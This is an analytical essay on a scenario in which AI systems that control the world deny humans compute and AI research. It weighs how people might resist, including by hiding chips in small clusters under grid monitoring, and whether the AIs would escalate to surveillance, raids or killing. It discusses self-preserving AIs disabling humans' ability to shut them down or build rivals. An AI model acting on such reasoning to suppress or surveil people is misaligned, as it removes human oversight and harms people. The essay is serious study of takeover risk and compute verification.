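# Human resistance to AI-imposed limits on compute and research, and the path to tighter control

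## What would people be denied, and why would AI systems deny it?

Building a powerful AI system takes a great deal of compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run AI models. It also takes research, because developers who know how to use their chips well can build a much better system with the same hardware. Whoever controls both compute and research can decide who else gets to build AI. Capability denial means keeping a group from the compute, knowledge or research it would need to build a powerful technology, and states already practice it on one another. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein gives the example of Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which Israel hoped would stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons.

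AI systems might one day do the same to people. None has, so any discussion of the matter has to start from a scenario.

In this scenario, several AI systems hold most of the economic and military power. Their goals differ, but they have agreed on who gets what and are at peace with one another. People have good doctors and more money than their grandparents had, run their own schools and town councils, and can use AI services for most purposes. But they are not allowed to own a large data center, run a chip factory without supervision, or do research on how to train AI models. The restricting AIs (the one or more systems that impose these limits) carry out inspections to check that people comply.

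One commenter on *Linkpost Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk* expected that AIs with different designs and owners, even ones competing furiously, would make peace with each other and exclude people from the deal, much as European powers did with their native allies. This is only an analogy, so it shouldn't carry much weight. The comment also doesn't mention that native allies had something to offer as long as the Europeans were still fighting one another. People would presumably be in the same position while AI systems were still rivals, but the scenario begins after that period has ended.

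In this scenario, people could not win a war against the AIs, but they have built powerful AI before and could do it again with enough chips. The AIs might limit compute and research to prevent this. A new system would have no commitment to the settlement among the existing ones. It could copy itself onto any hardware it reached, and it might offer to help one of the established AIs against the others. Even a town with no army might therefore be a threat if it had a large data center.

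Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe a motive of this kind. An AI that seeks to preserve itself has to avoid being switched off, so it may be rational for it, if it can, to end its dependence on people and then make sure that they cannot disable it later. Their argument concerns the off-switch, but people could also disable the systems in charge by building a rival AI, so the same reasoning applies to rivals. The reasoning also supports measures far beyond restricting compute. Bengio and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, killing everyone would remove the threat completely. Anyone who thinks that AIs would deny people compute therefore has to explain both why the AIs would not simply ignore human computing and why they would stop at restricting it.

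### Would a much stronger AI need to restrict human computing?

In the 2022 post *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra argued that the most straightforward way of training very powerful AI would probably end with AI systems taking control from people, unless developers took specific precautions. Some readers debated in the comments what those systems would then do about the humans who were left.

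One commenter thought AI systems would hardly have to do anything. An AI with far more compute than people could ever get from Earth could let them build all the computers they liked, because it would defeat whatever they trained. It wouldn't need to watch them especially closely.

This seems right as a claim about a very late stage, but it depends heavily on the AI having resources far beyond the Earth's. While AIs and people still draw on the same power plants and chip factories, a secret human project might hold a thousandth of the world's compute, which is far more than a trillionth. The argument is also only about hardware. A better training method can make up for a lot of missing chips, which is a reason for the denial in the scenario to cover research as well. The commenter was also picturing a single superpower. If power were balanced among several AIs, a small newcomer could matter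 far more than its size suggests, because it might give the side it joined the advantage.

A second commenter accepted that the gap would be enormous but still doubted the conclusion. An army of a billion would barely notice a hundred soldiers, but the commenter was less sure that an AI with a trillion times the compute would be as untroubled by a smaller AI. They knew of no worked-out account of fights between minds of very different ability, or of how many resources the stronger one would need to defend itself. Nine days later, the same commenter gave a more careful version of the argument. The smaller AI probably would not threaten the larger one's existence, but the larger one would still have a reason to kill people if the trouble they might cause was notably worse for it than the effort of killing them.

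That shifts the question from whether people could win, which is easy to answer, to how much trouble they could make. The second question is harder but more useful, because a threat can be worth suppressing even when it is too weak to fear. However, the commenter admitted to finding the amount of trouble confusing to estimate, which makes it a weak basis for predictions.

The comparison also leaves out restriction, an option between tolerating human computing and killing everyone. Tolerance risks the damage that a human-built rival might do. Killing everyone also has downsides for the AIs, including the loss of whatever they value about people or get from them. Restriction takes resources for monitoring and enforcement, and anything that slips through could still do damage. If restriction takes few resources, an AI might find tolerance too risky and still have no reason to kill anyone. *Notes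 on fatalities from AI takeover* treats the killing of humans as partly a matter of this kind of weighing. One way people could die, on its account, is that keeping them alive takes more effort than the AIs are motivated to make. On that view, even a faint preference for living humans could decide the matter if it took little effort to stop them from causing trouble.

A third commenter argued that the ruling AIs could control people and provide for them using a tiny portion of the Solar System's resources. The AIs could assign each person many small police drones, each superintelligent (far more capable than any human), that would watch the person continually and could stop any physical action. They would also put controls into all computers and robots. People could live in great wealth but would never get the chance to build anything that endangered their rulers.

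A reply objected that such a guard would have to hold for an extremely long time. Some future genius might work out in their head how to program an AI, tell others, and find a place to run it that the drones had missed. The objection has some merit. Suppose the chance of a successful escape were one in a trillion each year. Over the Sun's remaining five billion years or so, the cumulative chance would be about half a percent. Over 10^36 years, the objector's rough estimate of how long life could last in this universe, escape would be almost certain. But this calculation assumes that the guards never improve, and it has little bearing on what AIs would do in the first century of their rule.

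A more serious difficulty is that the drones would take a small share of the AIs' resources only after the AIs had acquired the Solar System. On a crowded Earth with today's sort of industry, watching billions of people closely would take considerable resources. And even if AIs could easily make people wealthy, they wouldn't necessarily do so. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* grants that AI might arrive smoothly and that superintelligence is moderately likely to be somewhat nice, but guesses that most biological humans would die, or die out, some 10 to 80 years later. This is also a guess, but it shows that someone can be optimistic about the AIs' intentions without expecting the comfortable confinement that the third commenter described.

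If the third commenter is right about a late stage, control would be total from the first day of that stage, whereas if the first commenter is right, AIs would not need to control people at all. Restrictions would grow step by step only while AIs were strong enough to impose a denial but not yet strong enough to impose it perfectly or to stop caring. The rest of the argument applies only to that period, and nobody knows how long it would last.

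### Four links from denial to coercion

Being shut out of AI development is one thing, and living under close surveillance and force is another. The claim under examination is that the first would lead to the second, in four links:

1. Denial: AI systems keep people from large-scale compute and AI research.
2. Resistance: some people refuse to comply, fight back, or get around the rules in secret.
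3. Tighter control: the AIs respond with deeper monitoring and more force.
4. A cheaper next step: the tighter control leaves people weaker, so that the next restriction costs the AIs less to impose.

The last link in the chain feeds back into the first, so controls would tighten step by step and seldom be loosened. Without this feedback, the argument would predict a single crackdown, perhaps followed by a stable but unpleasant peace.

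The links rest on different kinds of evidence. Whether AIs would impose a denial at all is a theoretical question for now, and people typically argue about it as they do in the comments under Cotra's post, by comparing downsides that nobody has measured. Resistance is an empirical matter, since historians and political scientists have studied how people responded to bans, embargoes and occupations. Tighter control by human authorities is also an empirical matter, because governments have often had to decide what to do about people who break their rules. But those governments consisted of people, and AI systems might interpret the same behavior differently or have easier ways of responding to it. The claim that each step makes the next one easier comes mainly from bargaining theory, although the price of surveillance can be looked up.

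Two mechanisms could lead to tighter control. The AIs might mistrust people, taking resistance or even ordinary self-protection as a sign of hostile plans, and restrict them further to be safe. Or people might lose bargaining power, in which case the AIs could take more even if they knew people meant no harm, because people could no longer deter them. Reassuring the AIs would help only in the first case.

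Whether people should accept a comfortable life capped below what is technically possible is a separate moral question. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) says a future under AI control would not be good even if people were materially well off, but whether the four links hold does not depend on the answer.

### Why there should be a deal to strike

The whole chain faces an obvious objection. Crackdowns have downsides, and so does resistance. If both sides would be better off with a settlement, why wouldn't they simply agree on one?

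Goldstein takes the bargaining model of war, a standard model in political science, from James Fearon's 1995 work and applies it to AI systems and humanity. Two parties, A and B, want shares of a prize of size 1. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, the fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, and the winner takes the rest. On average, then, A can expect *p*(1 − *d*) from a war and B can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These amounts add up to 1 − *d*, so if the parties don't fight, they have an extra *d* to divide between them.

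Suppose A and B are equally likely to win a war that would destroy a fifth of the prize. Each expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting, so both do better with any peaceful split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. If A's chance of winning is only 30 percent, A expects 0.24 and B expects 0.56, so the acceptable splits give A between 0.24 and 0.44. If *p* is A's chance of winning and *d* is the share of the prize that war destroys, A's share can range from *p*(1 − *d*) to 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). (Goldstein's text gives the upper end as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), a slip that would leave no range at all when the odds are even.) The odds shift this range, but its width is always *d*. So however uneven the odds, both sides prefer some deal to a fight, as long as fighting destroys something and they agree on each side's chance of winning.

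A side's disagreement point is what it would get if bargaining failed. If someone selling a used car has a standing offer of $5,000 from a dealer, their disagreement point is $5,000, and they will not take less from a neighbor. In the model, each side's disagreement point is its expected return from war.

Leverage is what one side can withhold from the other, or the harm it can do if no agreement is reached. A homeowner who has not yet paid the last installment has leverage over the builder. In the model, a weak party's leverage lies largely in *d*, the damage that a fight would do. Suppose the restricting AIs have a 95 percent chance of winning a conflict over control of the world's compute. If the conflict would destroy a fifth of the compute, the AIs can expect 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 from fighting, so they would do better to let people keep any share up to 24 percent. If it would destroy only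 a hundredth, the most they would concede falls to about 6 percent, even though their chance of winning is the same.

The model requires only parties that prefer more of the prize to less, can anticipate what the other side will do, and act on it. AIs could meet these conditions without hating anyone or feeling anything, just as a chess program takes its opponent's queen without hostility. Bengio and colleagues similarly attribute the catastrophes they describe to AI systems trying to achieve their goals, not to malice.

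The model applies only when the parties are somewhat comparable in strength. Goldstein limits the analysis to AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. People do not bargain with the ants whose hills they step on, because the ants cannot do them any serious harm in return. In the model's terms, *d* is almost zero and *p* is almost 1, so the largest concession worth making to the ants is close to nothing. The commenters raised the same limit when they asked whether a vastly superior AI would need to take any notice of human computers.

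Trade could give the AIs another reason to settle. *AI rights for human safety* argues that letting AIs own property and make contracts would favor peace, because the gains from trade far exceed those from war. That is plausible as long as each side has something the other wants. But a reader of the proposal asked whether sufficiently capable AIs with property rights wouldn't soon own all the property. If they did, people would have little left to offer.

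A commitment problem arises when two sides both prefer a deal to conflict, but the deal falls through because one of them cannot bind itself to keep it later. For example, an employee might ask a firm to pay for a two-year degree and promise to stay on afterward. Both would gain, but the degree will bring the employee better offers from elsewhere, and if no contract can enforce the promise, the firm may sensibly refuse. Bengio and colleagues expect a similar problem with a self-preserving AI that is useful to people but not yet able to overpower them. It might strike a bargain that benefits both sides, but the bargain would probably last only until the AI was capable of taking over. Goldstein also thinks that commitment problems are especially likely between AIs and people, as are disagreements about who would win a conflict.

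## How could people resist or evade the denial?

People who objected to the limits on AI could try to evade them secretly, refuse to cooperate with the AIs, or challenge the limits openly. To evade the limits, they might keep undeclared chips, divert declared ones to a forbidden use, get more out of a permitted amount of compute, or continue research from papers that are already public. They could refuse to cooperate by withholding something the AIs need, such as labor, electricity, maintenance or consent. Open challenges include lawsuits, protests, sabotage and armed force.

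Refusal gives people bargaining power through what they can withhold, while sabotage and force do so through the harm they can cause. Evasion doesn't depend on bargaining, because if it worked, people would have a powerful AI of their own whether or not the restricting AIs agreed to it.

### Hiding compute and research

An evader needs chips, electricity, a few skilled people and secrecy. Evasion doesn't require the AIs to depend on people, so it could remain possible long after strikes had stopped working. Its success depends on how much the AIs can see. Nobody has studied this directly, but several researchers have asked how large a secret project someone could run, and how soon inspectors would find it, if human governments agreed to limit AI development.

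The usual unit of compute is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, lists Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest AI data center by this measure, with about 1.1 million. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues judge that sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably locate sites of around 10,000. Finding the large ones might take only days or weeks.

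Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, are less confident. They agree that most sites of 10,000 or more chips would be detectable, mainly by satellite, if nobody tried to conceal them. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A site of 100 chips fits in a shipping container and has no distinctive appearance. One program for spotting data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, though this is a single analysis with few small sites. They could not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if someone were actively hiding them.

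Koopmanschap and Barten also used chip supply to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips produced, public information linked 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips, or 5 percent, unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could therefore contain roughly a million chips at most, though most of the untraced chips probably belong to ordinary small owners.

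The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a lower figure in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). It estimates that the United States and China could together trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Even if that gave inspectors plenty of time, the restricting AIs might not feel able to wait until a hidden project was strong enough to defeat them.

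All these estimates become less reliable for small sites, and developers no longer need a large one, because they can split a training run among many small clusters that periodically exchange results. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculated how hard it would be to find such a run in the United States. A cluster of 16 H100s, with cooling, draws about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as some 20 American homes. Utilities could easily spot a cluster with its own meter, but one inside a larger business would not stand out, so someone would have to inspect the site. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 sites use enough electricity to mask such a cluster.

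Suppose the secret developers want to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that make up training) within two years. They would need about 131 of these clusters. If inspectors visit a randomly chosen share *s* of the candidate sites, the chance that they miss all 131 is about (1 − *s*)^131. This falls to 5 percent when *s* is 2.3 percent, or roughly 5,300 visits over the two years. Inspectors who check fewer than one site in forty would therefore probably find part of the project. Smaller runs need fewer clusters, which makes them much harder to catch:

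| Size of secret training run | 16-chip clusters needed | Inspections a year for a 95 percent chance of finding one within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | about 24,100 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | about 2,650 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | about 270 |

The US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so a government could manage any of these numbers. But Parshall accepts that inspectors might miss a run of 10^25 FLOP, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid anything above 10^24. The numbers in the table also depend on inspectors never overlooking a cluster when they visit the right building, and Parshall leaves aside evaders who generate their own power.

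Electricity theft by cannabis growers in British Columbia is a partial precedent. In the early 2010s, they were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that this took place at about 4,000 sites, each using about as much power as a 16-chip cluster. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the electricity entering each part of its network with the amount its meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent. Some theft evidently continued, but a few surviving sites might not be enough for AI development.

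Parshall seems to disagree with Koopmanschap and Barten about small sites mostly because they describe different observers. A government can watch a foreign rival by satellite without the rival's help, but it needs cooperation from utilities to monitor power and the right of entry to inspect buildings. If the AIs enforcing the limits ran the grid and could enter any building, they would be in the position of the observer Parshall describes, possibly with far more inspectors. On these numbers, a large secret project would be unlikely to last long under them, though a small one might.

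Suppliers and colleagues could also expose evaders. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory onward because they doubt that anyone can reliably detect secret data centers. However, Epoch AI describes evidence of large-scale chip smuggling into China despite US export controls. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that custody records and whistleblower programs could work even against small, scattered clusters. Parshall estimates that 130 clusters would keep one or two technicians busy full time. Electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice something odd, and any of these people could report it.

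Research is harder to restrict than hardware because people can read old papers and work out new ideas by hand, without using detectable amounts of electricity. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 ways of checking compliance with research limits, covering secret projects, high-risk organizations, declared chips and the spread of knowledge. Its ranking treats privacy concerns as a drawback, which AI enforcers might not do. Still, researchers usually need chips to test ideas about training, so a shortage of compute would slow secret research too.

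Better methods could make limits harder to enforce over time. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, people will be able to do more each year with the same hidden chips. *Introducing Plan A* warns that once a university-scale computer can train a dangerous AI, anyone could be hiding one, and that stopping the trend entirely might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions." The warning is about human governments, but AIs trying to enforce a permanent denial would have the same problem.

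People would also start with capable AI models that they could run themselves. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best in the world 6 to 12 months earlier, although the real lag may be longer because developers often tune small models to do well on tests. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best models that anyone can download trailed the best closed ones by four months on average in early 2026. These figures don't show that hobbyists could soon catch up with the restricting AIs, because companies with large data centers trained the models that hobbyists run. If the denial stopped companies from training and releasing new models, people with ordinary computers would have only the ones already downloaded.

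### Withholding work and consent

Refusal works only while the AIs need what people withhold. A strike could do real damage if human technicians still repair the power plants and run the chip factories, but it would mostly hurt the strikers once robots can do those jobs.

Workers can have considerable power in the meantime. In February 2020, hospital workers in Hong Kong went on strike to demand that the government close the border with mainland China against the coronavirus. The government closed all but three of its border checkpoints, according to Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020). A strike by essential workers is hard to defeat because replacing or punishing them may interrupt a service that everyone relies on. But a strike is completely visible, and its organizers have to persuade many people to take part at once.

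A strike is hard to organize even when everyone wants it to succeed. Suppose lifting the ban on AI research would be worth $100,000 to you, and joining the strike would raise its chance of success by one in a million. Joining is then worth ten cents to you, and you might lose a day's pay or go to prison. If the strike succeeds without you, you get the $100,000 anyway. Economists call this the collective action problem. Each person does better by leaving the risk to others, so a group may fail to act for a goal that all its members share. Friends, unions and churches can help by making it embarrassing not to join, and people also join out of anger or duty. But the problem gets worse as the risk to each participant rises.

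The political scientist James C. Scott lived in a Malaysian rice-growing village in the late 1970s and described the villagers' behavior in *Weapons of the Weak* (1985). Poor villagers seldom confronted the landowners, but they worked slowly, stole small amounts of grain, pretended not to understand, and complied in public while ignoring the rules in private. Scott called this everyday resistance. It needs little planning or leadership, and each act can benefit the person who does it even if nobody else joins in.

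Everyday resistance to a compute denial might mean a factory worker losing track of a few chips, or a local official taking months to register a computer room. An overseer would find it hard to tell whether either was defiant or just careless. Many such acts together can make a rule unworkable, though they rarely get it repealed. These tactics rely on poor supervision, such as that of a landlord who can't watch every field. A system that records each chip and compares each worker's pace with the average would detect much more.

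Scott's village also shows what happens when machines take over the work. Landowners had begun to hire combine harvesters, which deprived poorer families of wages. Groups of women who planted the rice tried to withhold their labor from farmers who used the machines, but gave in when the farmers threatened to bring in outside crews. No machine could yet do the women's job, but their refusal failed because other people would have done it.

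People's consent might matter for longer than their labor. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to come under control because their owners declare them. If millions of owners refused, inspectors would have to search for all those chips, and the few people with something serious to hide would be harder to find. AIs with enough machines could do the searching themselves, so even this refusal would only delay control.

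### Open contest, and soldiers who change sides

Open challenges vary in what they require. A lawsuit can work only if the AIs follow the court's rulings, and filing one shows them who objects and why. Saboteurs need access to something the AIs value. The AIs would see the damage but might not know who caused it, and it could hurt them even if they no longer needed human workers. People who use armed force need weapons and organization, and in the scenario they have no realistic chance of winning a war. Unarmed protesters, however, have brought down governments that could easily have beaten them in a fight.

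The best-known evidence comes from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, whose 2011 book *Why Civil Resistance Works* compared violent and nonviolent campaigns since 1900. Chenoweth's later essay covers 628 campaigns up to 2019 that tried to remove a national government, win independence or expel an occupier. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its aim within a year of its peak. Among the 565 campaigns that had ended, about 51 percent of the nonviolent ones succeeded outright and 33 percent failed completely. Of the violent ones, about 26 percent succeeded and 61 percent failed completely.

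Chenoweth reports that peaceful campaigns keep their advantage over armed ones after accounting for the type of regime, its repression and its military strength, which suggests the advantage doesn't arise just because people choose peaceful methods against weak governments. They mainly attribute it to defection, in which soldiers, officials and others the ruler depends on stop cooperating. Far more people are willing to join a peaceful march than an armed group, so the crowd is larger and more varied, and more of the people who keep the government running have some connection to it. In Serbia in 2000, security forces refused orders to fire on demonstrators. In South Africa, white business owners came to support the anti-apartheid movement after strikes, boycotts and sanctions.

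These methods have worked less well recently. The success rate of nonviolent campaigns reached 65 percent in the 1990s but has been below 34 percent since 2010, while the rate for violent campaigns has been only 8 percent. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab reports that about 90 percent of mass movements demanding democracy have failed since 2010. That figure covers a different set of movements from Chenoweth's count, so it doesn't by itself show that success rates have fallen further since then.

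Researchers disagree about the reason, and Chenoweth's emphasis has shifted. Waging Nonviolence (2017) reported Chenoweth's suggestion that governments had become cleverer, for example by securing the loyalty of elites and infiltrating opposition groups. In the 2020 essay, Chenoweth puts more weight on the movements. Their average peak size had fallen from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent. They relied too much on street demonstrations and social media, and over half had a violent fringe. Chenoweth also points out that organizing online makes surveillance easier. AI enforcers would be well placed to exploit this, whichever explanation is right.

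All of these campaigns faced human soldiers and officials. If machines did the enforcing, the most important part of the mechanism would be missing, because a police drone has no family or neighbors to influence it. It might still refuse an order if its developers had trained it to refuse orders of that kind, but a larger crowd would not necessarily make refusal more likely. And if thousands of drones ran the same model, they might all refuse or all comply, so there would be no early defectors to encourage the rest.

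Part of the mechanism would remain. The AIs might still employ people to guard data centers or inspect factories, and those people could change sides. The scenario also involves several AIs with different goals. One that cared somewhat about people, or was unhappy with its share of the settlement, might oppose a brutal crackdown by another. That AI would be more like the South African business owners than the Serbian police. But the AIs have already made peace, and protesters would have to give the dissenting AI a good reason to risk it. Chenoweth and Stephan's data can't show how often this would happen, and I would not apply the 51 percent figure to it.

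### Would people who lived well resist at all?

Most people might do nothing. They have never trained an AI model or owned a data center, few ever planned to, and in the scenario they would still live comfortably. Hardly anyone feels oppressed by the ban on keeping enriched uranium at home, and children who grew up under the limits might find them just as normal.

The collective action problem strengthens this argument. When life is comfortable, people have more to lose from being caught and less to gain from winning. Large movements also seem to be unusual even under much worse conditions. In Chenoweth's data, the average campaign since 2010 involved barely one person in eighty at its peak, even though these campaigns were trying to overthrow governments, often brutal ones. A movement for the right to train neural networks would presumably struggle to attract as many people.

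Comfort doesn't guarantee obedience, however. Hong Kong was a rich city in 2019 when huge crowds protested against a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China. Many of the protesters had little reason to expect to be extradited themselves, but they objected to what the bill implied about who governed the city. People might likewise resist a ban on AI research if they saw it as proof that humans no longer ran their own affairs, or if they doubted that the AIs would keep them comfortable once nobody could challenge the AIs.

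I think the argument that people would accept the limits is fairly strong when applied to strikes and mass protest, but much weaker when applied to evasion. If only one person in 100,000 were determined to build a forbidden AI, that would still be 80,000 people in a world of eight billion. Most of them would lack the skills or the chips, but a secret project would need far fewer than 80,000 people. A contented majority would make their work harder, because neighbors and technicians would have less reason to keep quiet about what they saw.

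## When would AI systems mistake resistance for a threat?

Suppose the restricting AIs discover a secret data center beneath a hospital. The people who built it might want to design medicines, protect themselves in case the AIs turn on them, or train a rival AI and take power. The same chips would serve any of these purposes, so the AIs would have to infer what the builders wanted from little evidence, and could be too suspicious or too trusting.

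Governments face a similar problem when a neighboring state starts building warships and they can't tell whether it is frightened or ambitious. Most of the relevant theory concerns such arms races and usually assumes two states of comparable strength, so some of it applies poorly to people who could never win a war against the AIs.

### Two models with opposite advice

In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, the political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted two accounts of how hostility grows. In the spiral model, both sides mainly want to be safe. One arms as a precaution, the other takes this as a hostile act and arms in turn, and the first concludes that it was right to worry. In the deterrence model, one side is an aggressor. It makes small demands to test its opponent and demands more each time the opponent gives way.

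A government caught in a spiral of mutual fear should reassure its opponent, even at some risk to itself, but one that faces an aggressor should stand firm from the start. Either policy does harm in the wrong situation, and Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) gives examples of both mistakes from Europe between the world wars. France kept a large army and reacted quickly to any German assertiveness, which may have fed hostility in the 1920s. Britain later tried to satisfy Hitler's grievances, a policy that would have suited a Germany content with modest changes to its position but was disastrous because Hitler wanted far more.

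Spirals can start because much of what makes one state safer makes others less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy that could protect its trade, but any such navy could also cut off Germany's trade and colonies, whatever the British intended.

People who are sure of their own good intentions easily mistake resistance for a threat. In 1949, a US senator suggested to Secretary of State Dean Acheson that the treaty creating NATO should worry only countries that were planning an attack, just as a law against burglary worries only burglars. Acheson agreed, and said that any country that felt targeted should remember the Biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." Jervis points out that, by this reasoning, anyone who objects to the treaty proves their own guilt. AIs that impose limits on humans could reason the same way. If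 they believed that a ban on training AI hurt only people who planned to use AI against them, they would treat a lawsuit or a hidden chip as proof of such a plan.

Some spirals involve no mistake. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* separates blunders from tragedies. In a tragedy, a state knows that its defenses will frighten its neighbor but sees no other way to be safe. Some blunders come from a false belief that threats make opponents comply, which leads a state to follow each failed punishment with a harsher one. Others come from misjudging what the opponent has at stake. In 1950, for example, the United States underestimated how much China wanted to keep American troops away from the Yalu River, on China's border with Korea. Better understanding would prevent the blunders but not the tragedies. AIs that knew exactly why people were afraid might still restrict them if the AIs saw no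 other way to protect themselves.

### When a hidden data center looks like a weapon

According to Jervis, the severity of the security dilemma depends partly on whether attack or defense has the advantage. One test is how much a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. If a few cents are enough, the state can wait to see what the rival intends. But if it takes several dollars, or if whoever strikes first is likely to win, the state may have to act on thin evidence. Similarly, a police officer in a dark alley, facing a suspect who seems to be holding a weapon, may shoot an innocent person without malice because hesitating could be fatal.

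How AIs enforcing the limits would see a hidden data center depends on how quickly it could hurt them. They would have little time to investigate if a newly trained system could copy itself across the world in a day and shift the balance of power among existing AIs, but they could watch it and intervene later if it would need years to become dangerous. The AI Futures Project's estimate that a secret project would need over a decade to gain a decisive advantage supports the slower case. But that estimate concerns projects hidden from human governments, and a group of rival AIs might be easier to destabilize.

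After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could be fairly relaxed about revolutions in Europe, because an enemy would have to show its intentions before reaching an island. Austria, which had strong neighbors on several sides, claimed a right to interfere in other countries' politics before trouble spread. AIs that had only just taken control might interfere early with resistance, as Austria did, and become more relaxed about it as their lead grew.

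The dilemma also depends on whether defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. A fixed fortress, for example, can't be used to invade another country. Russia built its railroads with a wider gauge than its neighbors, which made it harder to supply an army across the border in either direction. When such differences are visible, peaceful states can recognize each other and get some warning of an attack.

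A data center's purpose is hard to identify, because the same chips can model proteins or train a rival AI. Inspectors might learn something from the site's size, its stored data and any fast connection to other sites, but a patient group could keep all of these from looking suspicious until it was ready to act. Self-protection is the hardest purpose to recognize, because it may not differ from attack even in principle. An AI that could defend a town against the restricting AIs could probably also do them serious damage.

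Under a compute denial, hiding a large data center would not show that its owners were a threat. The AIs would confiscate any large data center that its owners declared, so a hospital would have as much reason to hide one as a group of rebels. Jervis notes that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive, and that many countries ban concealed weapons for this reason. But concealment suggests hostile intent only if peaceful people can safely do the same thing in the open. Iraq's secrecy about its weapons programs is the best-known case in which outsiders inferred too much from concealment.

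The AIs' precautions could also spread without any new evidence of hostility. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that each time he discussed the defense of India, every five years or so, the army had found another region that it needed to guard as a gateway. Each new possession had a border that also needed protection. AIs that began by guarding data centers might decide that they also had to guard chip factories, then the factories' suppliers, and then the universities that trained the engineers. People who lost control of a university would have good reason to feel threatened, even if the AIs thought they were only protecting the data centers.

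### What a discovery should tell the AIs

Even unbiased AIs could get caught in spirals. Many accounts of spirals blame psychological bias, but *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (Kydd, 1997) showed that bias isn't necessary. In Kydd's mathematical model of an arms race, both states reason correctly from what they know, and a military buildup by one can still make the other more afraid. If aggressive states are more likely to build weapons than peaceful ones, a rational observer should treat building weapons as evidence of aggression.

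How much building in secret should count as evidence of hostility depends on how often peaceful groups do it too. Suppose 1,000 groups have the skills to build a data center, and 100 of them are hostile to the AIs. Of the hostile groups, 90 percent build one in secret. Some harmless groups also build in secret, because they want compute for medicine or are afraid of the AIs. If the AIs discover a secret site and know nothing else about it, the chance that its builders are hostile is the number of secret sites built by hostile groups divided by the total number of secret sites.

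| Share of harmless groups that build secretly | Hostile sites | Harmless sites | Chance that a discovered site is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 90 | 90 | 50 percent |
| 30 percent | 90 | 270 | 25 percent |
| 60 percent | 90 | 540 | 14 percent |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. The hostile groups behave the same way in every row. Discovery is weaker evidence of hostility in the lower rows only because more harmless people are hiding too.

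Restricting compute could itself lead more harmless groups to hide. When anyone can rent compute openly, few harmless people hide their use of it. If the AIs ban large data centers, a hospital that would once have rented chips may build a secret site. If the AIs still assume that only 10 percent of harmless groups hide when the true figure has risen to 60 percent, they will put the chance that a discovered site is hostile at 50 percent, more than three times the correct figure.

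The error gets worse if the AIs also use the number of sites to estimate how many groups are hostile. In the last row, 630 of the 1,000 groups have secret sites. An observer who believes that 90 percent of hostile groups and only 10 percent of harmless ones build secret sites would infer from this total that about 660 groups are hostile, although the real number is still 100. If the AIs tightened the rules in response, more harmless groups would go underground, and the AIs would take that as further evidence of hostility.

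A good observer would therefore ask how frightened people are as well as what they want. In Kydd's model, each state is unsure whether the other is aggressive and how much the other fears it. A peaceful but frightened state may build weapons, so an observer who doesn't know about its fear can't easily tell it apart from an aggressor.

Peaceful states can sometimes reassure each other by not building weapons. Kydd finds this especially likely when a state is weak, or when an arms race and a war would be very expensive for it. People in the scenario would meet both conditions, so many might obey the limits partly to show that they were harmless. But restraint is persuasive only if an aggressor would be reluctant to copy it. Handing over a few worn-out chips proves very little, and a group that gives up everything may be unable to protect itself if the AIs turn out to be hostile. The restraint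 also has to be visible, and nobody can easily show that they have no secret data center.

### When a one-in-seven chance is enough

The restricting AIs might raid harmless groups even if they reasoned correctly. Suppose a hostile group's AI would do 100 units of damage to them, and they would lose 5 units by raiding a site, including any lost trade and any value they placed on the people they hurt. A raid is then worthwhile if the chance of hostility is above 5 percent. If the chance is 14 percent, or one in seven, each raid prevents about 14 units of damage on average. The AIs would therefore raid every site they found, even though they knew that six out of seven belonged to harmless people.

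In this case the AIs would act at either 14 or 50 percent, so misreading the evidence makes no difference. It matters only if their threshold for action lies between the two. If a raid set them back 30 units, well-informed AIs would leave the site alone and badly informed ones would attack it. The more the AIs cared about people, or depended on them, the higher their threshold would be. Better information would therefore help people most if the AIs already had some reason to spare them.

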